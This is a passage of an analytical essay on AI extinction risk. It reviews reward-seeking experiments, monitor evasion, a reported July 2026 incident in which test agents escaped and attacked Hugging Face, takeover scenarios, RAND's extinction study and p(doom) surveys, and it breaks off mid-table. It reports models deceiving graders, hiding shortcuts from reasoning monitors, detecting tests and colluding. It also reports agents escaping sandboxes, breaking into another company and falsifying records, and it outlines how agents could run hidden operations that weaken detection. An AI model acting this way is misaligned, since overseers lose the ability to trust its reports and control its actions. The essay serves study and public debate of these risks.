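The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty was rewarded, so training had not simply made the model more dishonest. The fake documents did not make it dishonest either, since it had broken the promise about as often before it saw them as it did in the 87 percent condition.

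In one transcript, the late version wrote that leadership wanted honesty but that the grader would fail an honest answer. It then wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and broke the promise. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript for its clarity, but each percentage comes from about 300 runs.

The same thing happened with trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less during training. The effect was also stronger in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. On one measure,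 the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in an OpenAI model and from 2 to 15 in a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

This experiment has a proper comparison and measures how often the behavior occurs. It defines reward-seeking by what a model does when its beliefs about the grader change, so the result does not depend on whether a model can "want" anything. But it covers a single training run and mostly short tasks, and it does not show how o3 behaved after safety training. Training a model on fake documents may also change it in unintended ways.

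### Misconduct that is harder to see

Newer results suggest that developers can reduce some kinds of misconduct while making others harder to detect. In October 2026 Google reported that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it had tried to game its grading during training.

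OpenAI's November results were also mixed. Its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

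A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between users and graders directly in a prompt, one model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Good results on such tests are therefore weaker evidence than they look, as MIRI has long argued. They are still evidence, because nobody has shown that models recognize every test or that they behave much worse when they don't recognize one.

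### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks, with their safeguards deliberately reduced, when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. An independent investigation later found that about 700 agents had taken part and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

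This was not a story researchers had written to provoke bad behavior, so it avoids one of Summerfield and colleagues' main complaints. It was still a test, and an unusual one, because the agents' task was to hack something, though nobody had asked them to hack Hugging Face.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool an automated scorer, which they expected to check for cheating. She had assumed they were trying to steal the answers, but they already had a way to get those by cheating.

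Two other discoveries worried her more. Some agents, often under pressure from the others, risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained a disguised action. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but people would have relied on the same records. The investigators noticed these attempts only on the second-to-last day of their work.

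### A step toward takeover

Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July attack seemed to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She means how far the attack went toward a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. In the earlier cases, a single agent typically altered a test or read a file it was not supposed to see. In July, agents cooperated on a large scale, pursued projects that outlasted any one of them, and tried to hide what they had done.

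Cotra fears that another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of its future models, which governments might by then depend on too. She expected agents to be able to start such an operation within about six months, or by roughly the end of February 2027.

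Other writers see the incident as a failure of alignment that better security cannot fix. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that developers must correct the way they train models but do not know how. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander calls the incident a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways nobody intended.

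The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, uses a more restrained scale. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels, starting at Level 0, where nobody has seen signs of trouble. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real systems. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2.

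Cotra's comparison is useful as a warning about how quickly the misconduct had grown. Her "50%" is harder to accept, because it depends on the assumption that cheating on a test is a step toward taking over a company. The agents had shown that they could cooperate and deceive, but not that they would try to keep control of anything once the test no longer mattered.

### A failure of security

Many security professionals think OpenAI was simply careless. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Control. Ownership. Perspective* after a similar incident at the AI Security Institute, where an agent under test had breached the software site GitHub. He points out that nobody was fully monitoring the agents in real time in the OpenAI, Anthropic or Institute cases. The Institute promised to monitor all such tests from then on and to make sure it could stop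 an agent, and Martin thinks everyone else should do the same.

He compares agents to badly behaved small children and says their owners should expect to be liable for what they do, just as parents are responsible for setting limits. He also thinks people have exaggerated the incidents, which did negligible harm. At about the same time, he writes, the Iranian state apparently came close to disrupting water supplies in parts of the United States without using AI, and far fewer people noticed.

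This argument is persuasive about what went wrong in July, and Newport makes a similar charge of recklessness. But poor monitoring only explains why nobody stopped the agents. It doesn't explain why hundreds of them attacked another company, which is the question at issue in the alignment dispute. Martin accepts that the agents concealed things and took steps their operators did not want. The small harm in July is also weak evidence about what a more capable system with the same motives would do.

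Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, dispute the motives too. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question an absurd plan, as people can. In their view, language models merely extend the "plot" in front of them, so the blackmail and the attack on Hugging Face show the limits of the models' intelligence. They may be right about how models work, and they agree that AI still poses risks. But an agent that cannot question its plan can be very dangerous if it is good at carrying the plan out. And the late version of o3 did identify its plan as dishonest in its reasoning.

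### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), the leading defenders of the normal technology view, responded to the summer's events in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They try to combine the views of security professionals and AI safety researchers. They agree with the professionals that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they consider controlling AI agents an unsolved problem that requires more than applying 30-year-old security methods to a new kind of software. They think control will remain possible as agents improve only if people invest enough in it.

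Kapoor and Narayanan propose investing in better ways to control capable agents, in turning existing research into tools that companies can use, and in changing how companies are organized so that their staff use those tools. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also think that standards for how companies govern themselves should be a key way to "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase for slowing development.

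Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with safety researchers mainly about what a rogue agent implies. They think many of those researchers treat any rogue agent as inherently catastrophic because the researchers assume an endless list of dangers would follow. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify each danger and defend against it. Cyberattacks are urgent because agents can carry them out alone, and it is plausible that better agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders. Biological attacks and military AI need their own defenses.

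They also expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment. The July incident supports this view to some extent, since a monitored test with a working off switch would probably have ended quickly whatever the agents' goals were. But companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI, and if monitors might collude with the agents they watch, control depends partly on alignment. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, a LessWrong post written soon after the incident, points out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether another copy of the same model, used as a monitor, would have reported the agents or helped to hide them.

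Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge their own mistakes. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and so how quickly it could improve at hacking. The mistake about precautions damages their original case the most, because that case depended on companies taking them. One of the world's leading AI companies failed at control in July, even though control may not have been particularly hard.

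Kapoor and Narayanan think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up better. It predicts that dangerous behavior will become visible while agents are still too weak to do serious harm, so that society has time to react. In July the agents were bad at hiding their traces, the harm was small, and the public reaction was fierce. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace.

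Cotra interprets the same facts differently. She thinks the agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky", at least toward people, because they were focused on the scorer. If so, their visible misbehavior shows little about how well they could hide it. Investigators did find the falsified records, but they found them late, which supports her view. The continuity hypothesis has held up in one test so far. It would fail if a much more serious incident came to light only after agents had concealed it for months.

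### Seeking a score and seeking power

The LessWrong post describes the agents' apparent motive as "score-seeking", which means trying to get a high score on the current task regardless of instructions or consequences. A schemer hides its misalignment throughout development because it has a long-term aim. Either might break into a computer system, but a score-seeker has no further use for the system once its score is safe, and little reason to care if someone discovers the break-in later. It would probably report another agent's misconduct if doing so earned it a good score. A schemer would have reason to keep its access, avoid suspicion and protect other systems that shared its aim.

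Score-seeking is still dangerous, according to the post. A capable enough system might find that the surest way to get a high score was to disempower anyone who could lower it. Punishing the misconduct that developers notice could also leave the misconduct they miss in place, and Google's accident with written reasoning shows how that might begin. But a score-seeker would have to be more capable than a schemer to pose this kind of threat, and people are more likely to get warnings first.

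Most of the evidence from July fits score-seeking. The agents' sacrifices for one another fit it less well, because an agent interested only in its own score would not risk that score to help others. Cotra also saw agents trying to improve the group's abilities when this did not particularly help with their own tasks, which is the closest thing in her account to seeking power for its own sake. A more ordinary explanation is that developers train agents to work in teams, and the habit carried over to a team nobody had authorized. The LessWrong post had suggested before the investigation that such training might lead score-seekers to collude.

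The experiment by Højmark and colleagues cannot settle the matter either. They distinguish a model that seeks a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Both do what the grader rewards while it is watching, so the experiment gives the same result for both.

Researchers could test whether an agent is seeking a high score or lasting influence by making the two conflict. They might offer it a choice between a better grade and access to a computer that it could keep using after the test. An agent seeking a high score should take the grade. One that regularly gave up points for the access, without any instruction to value it, would be acting much more as the extinction argument predicts. So would an agent that resisted shutdown after finishing its work, tampered with the training of its successor, or covered for other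 agents when reporting them would have earned a higher score.

Summerfield and colleagues would be right to point out that one such result could be a fluke or role-play. It would be stronger evidence if it recurred under harmless cover stories as well as menacing ones, and in models that showed no sign of recognizing a test. As of December 2026, there is strong evidence that training can produce systems that knowingly break rules for a better score, but only weak evidence that any system has sought power for a purpose that continues after its task ends.

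## Whether anything could kill every human being

An AI system that sought power and got it might still be unable to kill everyone. People live on every continent, including in deserts and the Arctic, and some groups rarely meet outsiders. A disaster could destroy every large city and leave many of these groups alive. So showing that AI could do terrible harm is not enough to show that it could cause extinction.

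### Killing most people and killing everyone

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave about 820,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organization RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. An attacker who missed only one person in two million would leave about 4,100 survivors.

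No event in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could do so, reports that the influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90 percent of the people there, by one estimate, and still left millions alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Humans and their ancestors have survived asteroids and volcanoes for so long that one team puts the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, but that record can't be used to estimate the risk from new technologies.

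Isolated groups make extinction especially difficult. Suppose 100 communities could each survive alone, and a disaster has a 95 percent chance of destroying any one of them. If their fates are independent, the chance that it destroys all 100 is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6 percent.

Even if a disaster has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of many separate communities, at least one will probably survive. The odds change if a single cause, such as a drastic change to the atmosphere, reaches all of them at once, or if an enemy hunts for survivors. A plausible account of extinction needs a threat like one of these.

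Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the path to extinction into stages. AI causes some harm in the real world, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and then survival or recovery fails too. They insist that each stage needs its own evidence. In a simplified version of their formula, which covers extinction alone,

P(extinction through catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q),

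where Q is the chance that some people survive the catastrophe. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe with a probability of 10 percent, and thinks that people would survive it 95 times in 100, should put this risk of extinction at 0.5 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either number. They also count separately any permanent loss that happens without a catastrophe, such as a gradual transfer of power to AI.

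Most writing on AI extinction risk skips the stages between a catastrophe and the death of every human being. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains that people usually describe extinction risk vaguely, without concrete steps from present systems to disaster. Chin maps such steps for six kinds of risk. The pathway for biological and similar weapons runs from a capable model, through the release of a dangerous agent, to mass injury and death. That would be a catastrophe by Chin's definition, which requires only several million deaths or severe disruption of the world order, but extinction would take further steps.

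### The RAND study

Vermeer led RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most direct attempt to examine those steps. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

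RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their report at length on all three.

AI could contribute to a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, or if it deceived the people who make them or gained unauthorized control of the weapons. But RAND found no plausible way for such a war to cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they could not hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Scientists disagree about how bad the resulting "nuclear winter" would be. One team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine,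 which would still leave billions alive. Another team that modeled nuclear conflict found much less soot.

RAND could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely route to extinction, and could not rule it out. The researchers thought that pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone they infected, but that communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. An AI would have to reach those communities or kill them in some other way, and it would need people or capable robots to do the physical work. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the next century.

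The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. RAND thought people could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. Production on that scale would be hard to hide from international monitors.

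RAND's findings are somewhat more worrying than a headline about the difficulty of extinction would suggest. RAND found that one route to extinction would not work, could not rule out a second, and found a third physically possible but with no obvious role for AI. Vermeer himself writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

### What an AI would need

RAND concluded that an AI would fail to exterminate humanity unless it had all of the following:

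- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it

The last requirement poses the biggest problem for the extinction argument. People supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts that data centers need. RAND expects that if an AI killed most of those people, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down, probably before the AI could find the survivors. If an AI has reason to keep itself running, as instrumental convergence implies, it also has reason not to kill its maintainers until robots can replace them.

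This protection would weaken as robots improved. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warned policymakers that a software update might one day put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI. But a robot that can carry boxes cannot necessarily repair a power station or make advanced chips. An AI would need machines that could do all the work its survival depends on, including making more machines.

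RAND's first requirement is more doubtful. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, because each would require overcoming great obstacles and hiding the effort from people who would try to stop it. That is reasonable as long as people can stop the AI. An AI that already controlled the world's armies and factories would not need to hide. It could make the planet uninhabitable without aiming for extinction, just as people have destroyed the habitats of many animals they had nothing against.

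RAND mostly asked whether a given method could kill everyone while people were still free to resist. But conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to win. The Dutch army surrendered in May 1940 soon after German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, in a country of nearly nine million. An AI that first took control in a similar way could decide later what to do with the survivors, and take as long as it liked to do it.

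RAND also acknowledged that a capable attacker would probably combine several methods, in which case no single method would have to kill almost everybody. And survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that disasters can reinforce one another, but calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats together.

### Two extermination stories

In the best-known detailed scenarios, the AI overcomes RAND's obstacles by gaining control first. In the darker ending of "AI 2027", governments and companies give more and more authority to an AI they trust, and by 2030 it runs a huge robot economy. It kills most of humanity with biological weapons to take the land that people occupy, and sends drones after those who hide in bunkers or submarines.

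Sable, the imaginary AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, escapes from the company that built it, runs secretly on other computers, earns money and recruits people to help. It then releases an engineered disease. The disease does not kill everyone, but it makes the survivors rely on AI for treatment and on robots for labor, so they build more of both. Sable invents molecular machinery only after it has made itself far more intelligent. The machinery uses up so much of the Earth's matter and energy that nobody can live on the planet.

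| Step | "AI 2027" | Sable | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gets out of human control | Its makers trust it and give it authority | It escapes and hides | Models have escaped from tests. None is known to have hidden for long. |
| It gains money and helpers | Governments and companies supply them | It earns, steals and deceives | Agents can do paid work and carry out cyberattacks. Running a large secret organization is unproven. |
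| It no longer needs people | Robots run the economy | Survivors build robots to replace lost workers | Unproven |
| It attacks with disease | Most people die | Many people die, and the rest depend on AI | Unproven. RAND could not rule out extinction by this route. |
| It kills the survivors | Drones hunt them | Molecular machinery makes the Earth uninhabitable | Unproven. The machinery does not exist. |

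AI systems have not yet shown that they can get through even the early steps. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found existing systems incapable of making humanity lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face showed progress on some of these, but the agents still depended on a company's computers and the people who ran them.

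An unproven step weakens a particular story more than the general claim, because another AI might take a different path. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer Sable's story as a prediction. But in both stories the AI needs a way to manage without human workers, as it would in almost any story where it kills everyone and keeps running. One way to judge how close the danger is could therefore be to track how much of the supply of chips and electricity can be maintained by machines alone.

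### Marcus on complete annihilation

Gary Marcus has long found predictions of human extinction unconvincing, and calls them "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He told the Taipei Times in 2023 that he was not very worried about extinction, at least for now, "because the scenarios are not that concrete". He was more concerned that companies were building systems they could not control very well. In his September 2026 article addressed to Anderson Cooper, he objected that nobody had carefully explained how an AI's motives and intelligence would lead to complete annihilation.

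The complaint that the scenarios lack detail has weakened somewhat since 2023, because "AI 2027" and the story of Sable are both detailed. The complaint about motive is harder to answer. Defenders usually say an AI would kill people because they threatened it or because it wanted their resources. The first reason weakens as the number of survivors falls. A few hundred people on a remote island, with no computers and no army, pose no threat, and searching every such island would take resources the AI could use for its real goal.

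An extremely cautious AI might search for survivors anyway, since they could one day build a rival to it, but if it controlled the planet, it could watch them instead. A wish for resources better explains why an AI would kill everyone, but it leads to extinction only if the AI takes over every habitable place. An AI that needed a thousand factories would have no reason to expand that far. One that wanted as many factories as possible would, unless it cared at least slightly about people, because leaving them a small territory would require giving up very few resources.

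Killing everyone therefore requires more from the AI's goals than taking over does. MIRI would reply that a goal with no natural limit is quite likely, and that an AI has no more reason to reserve land for people than a builder has to go around an anthill. That might be right, but the July incident isn't evidence for it, because the agents apparently wanted high scores and had no obvious use for the whole Earth.

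Marcus's objection also doesn't prove that AI is safe, because an event can happen without anyone having explained it in advance, but it does count against near certainty that AI will kill everyone. A reviewer in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Even a successful overthrow would not explain why the AI would go on to kill the last survivors.

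### Means nobody has thought of

Defenders of the extinction argument often reply that a superintelligence would not limit itself to the methods on RAND's list. Nobody in 1900 could have included nuclear weapons on a list of ways to destroy a city, and scientists are still identifying new dangers. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, because they feared these organisms could evade the defenses of people, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies nobody has yet developed "plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of human extinction".

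The possibility that a superintelligence would discover new ways to kill people is a good reason not to treat RAND's three routes as a complete list. The weakness of this argument is that no finding about a known method can count against it. If RAND had ruled out all three routes, a defender of the argument could have pointed to a fourth that only a superintelligence would discover. Unknown technologies might also protect people, particularly if other AI systems were helping to defend them.

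Even an unknown method would have to obey the laws of physics, so some versions of the reply can be checked. MIRI's claim that self-replicating machinery might overheat the Earth is one of them. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose machines released a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, or 12,000 terawatts. The Earth radiates heat into space as if its temperature were about 255 kelvin, and that radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature. Ignoring effects such as melting ice, the planet would warm by about

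255 × (1.1^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 6°C.

That would be a disaster, but people could probably still live near the poles. It would also take about 600 times as much energy as humanity uses now. An industry the size of today's would have to double slightly more than nine times to use that much. People would have about nine years to notice if it doubled every year, or about nine months if it doubled every month, which is close to what MIRI has in mind.

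The dispute about this side effect is thus largely about how quickly automated factories could reproduce themselves, which people can measure while there are still few of them. Existing factories take years to build. MIRI's version would become less likely if robots did most factory work for a long period and industrial output still took years to double. Output that doubled every few months would be a very serious warning. Defenders who appeal to methods that nobody can describe have no comparable way to test their claim.

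Extinction as a side effect has some precedent, since people have wiped out many species without meaning to. Many of those species lived on a single island or ate only a few kinds of food. Rats, which live nearly everywhere and eat nearly anything, have survived centuries of attempts to exterminate them. People are more like rats in this respect. But rats have never faced the loss of breathable air, which an industry that grew without limit could eventually cause.

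### If some people survived

Even if extinction is very hard to bring about, AI could still kill an enormous number of people. A war that killed 5 billion would be by far the worst event in human history, yet it would leave more than 3 billion alive, about as many as in 1960. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, which would help whether or not AI caused the disaster. He supports research on AI safety but opposes stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and he regards the catastrophe as highly uncertain.

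The survivors' prospects would depend on who was in charge afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between a collapse that people can recover from and one that permanently removes their ability to rebuild. A smaller population that still had its knowledge, farmland and freedom might recover within a few centuries. If an AI had caused the disaster and still controlled the factories and weapons, the survivors might never regain power, and the AI could kill them later.

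AI could also take power permanently without killing anyone. The facts that make extinction difficult, such as the number of people and how widely they are spread, would do little to prevent this. A refuge on a remote island, with food for several thousand people, could save the species from a pandemic, but it would not help if a government had handed its decisions to AI and could not take them back.

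## How much the probability estimates are worth

Many people combine their views on AI's power, its goals and human survival into a single number called p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as an in-joke on LessWrong and became widely known in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. Published estimates range from under 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to at least 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

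These figures often refer to different outcomes. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. Either number could be reported as his p(doom), and a newspaper headline used the larger one.

The period matters too. At a steady 10 percent per decade, which is the lower limit of Hubinger's estimate for the next one, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be

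1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54 percent.

Someone who expects the danger to pass once people have learned to control superintelligence would not extend the figure in this way.

Other estimates are conditional. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, said 50 percent in October 2026, assuming that someone builds superintelligence. Someone who agreed with him but saw only a 40 percent chance of anyone building it this century would put the overall risk from it at 20 percent. Hinton has given two answers to the same question, more than 50 percent based on his own reading of the evidence, and between 10 and 20 percent after allowing for the views of people who disagree with him.

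### Carlsmith's six premises

Most people who give a p(doom) do not show how they reached it. Carlsmith (2021) showed his reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. Superforecasters have excellent records on questions about the next few years.

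| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
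| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's total comes from multiplying his six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1 percent.

Disagreements about individual premises can change the total a lot because the probabilities are multiplied. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40 to 80 percent each brings the total to 21 percent, while lowering both to 10 percent brings it to 0.3 percent. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises and got totals from about 1 to 40 percent.

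AI has advanced very quickly since 2021, which is a good reason to raise the probability of the first premise. But even raising it to 100 percent would bring Carlsmith's total only to about 8 percent. Anyone who wants a much higher total has to argue that alignment is harder than he thought, or that people are less likely to recover from a failure. Rapid progress might support both claims by leaving less time for research, but that needs its own argument.

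The last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, is partly an ethical judgment, and good forecasters have no special authority on it. The superforecasters gave it a 40 percent probability and Carlsmith gave it 95 percent. Using his figure instead of theirs would raise their overall estimate to about 0.5 percent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He had already warned that multiplying the probabilities of his premises gave too low a figure, because the premises left out some routes to catastrophe. He also saw reasons his estimate might be too high. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought predictions of this type are generally wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

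### Whether more steps make the answer too low

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is a mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance of clearing each, or about 2 percent for all six. After Trump cleared the first four, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance that he would clear the last two. Prediction markets put the chance at 74 percent, and Trump won the nomination.

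Yudkowsky gives three reasons why estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several stages come out too low. First, people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages really happened. For example, a candidate who has surprised everyone four times is probably stronger than they thought. Second, there may be ways to reach the end without passing through every stage. Third, people avoid giving any stage a very high probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

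The superforecasters' answers suggest that the effect is real. Their estimates for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, but they gave 1 percent when they estimated the whole scenario directly. Some of this gap may come from combining different people's answers, since multiplying the typical estimates for each premise does not necessarily give the typical estimate for the whole scenario.

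But one unlikely nomination does not show that the method is bad, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Jeff Kaufman, whose staged estimate Yudkowsky had criticized, replied that he had already taken the earlier stages into account, and he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A reader who had participated in an earlier forecasting project said its best forecasters used stages all the time. The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who lists ten independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each only a 5 percent chance will get a total of about 40 percent.

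Carlsmith checked his result by reducing the argument to three premises, which he put at 65, 35 and 20 percent. He again got a total of about 5 percent, though he admitted that he was already used to his original numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a total of 77 percent. The number of premises cannot explain the difference, because both men used three. They disagree about how hard alignment is and what happens if it fails.

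### What AI researchers say

The most widely quoted group estimate comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

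A worried minority can pull the mean that far above the median. If eight researchers say 5 percent and two say 60, the median is 5 and the mean is 16. So the survey's mean of about one in six does not show that a typical researcher puts the risk that high. The survey also gave no date and asked about extinction and disempowerment together.

Critics suspect that people who fear AI were more likely to take part in the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5 percent. This is a good response to the charge of bias. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, they may all be picking a small round number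 out of habit more than drawing on any knowledge of AI.

Other critics object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to answer them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as prophets and hides how uncertain they are. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people surveyed, 3,718 answered, and only 3 percent named existential risk.

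This survey is the source of the claim that few AI scientists regard extinction as their main worry, and it supports that claim well. But even the most common worry, malicious use, was named by only 10.6 percent. Misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs came next. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which is closely related to existential risk. The researchers answered two years before AI agents began breaking out of test environments.

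AI Impacts calls the newer survey's methods weaker and points out that only 4 percent of the people invited ended up in the results, compared with 15 percent in its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Whichever survey is better, the two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which already does harm.

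Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. Familiarity alone does not show who is right. People who fear extinction could conclude that the others have not done the reading, but people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. People who know a lot about vaccines tend to trust them more, and the same is probably true of astrology.

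### Superforecasters, specialists and newer polls

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 0.4 percent, and the AI experts' was about 3 percent. These figures are among the more useful because the question specified one outcome and a date.

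Several newer polls have used other groups of respondents and other wordings. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised 2026) reports the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and build a track record. A February 2026 survey covered 59 attendees at a summit on existential security. The Harvard study asked the audience at a public event a version of the AI Impacts question, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the original question to AI models.

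| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
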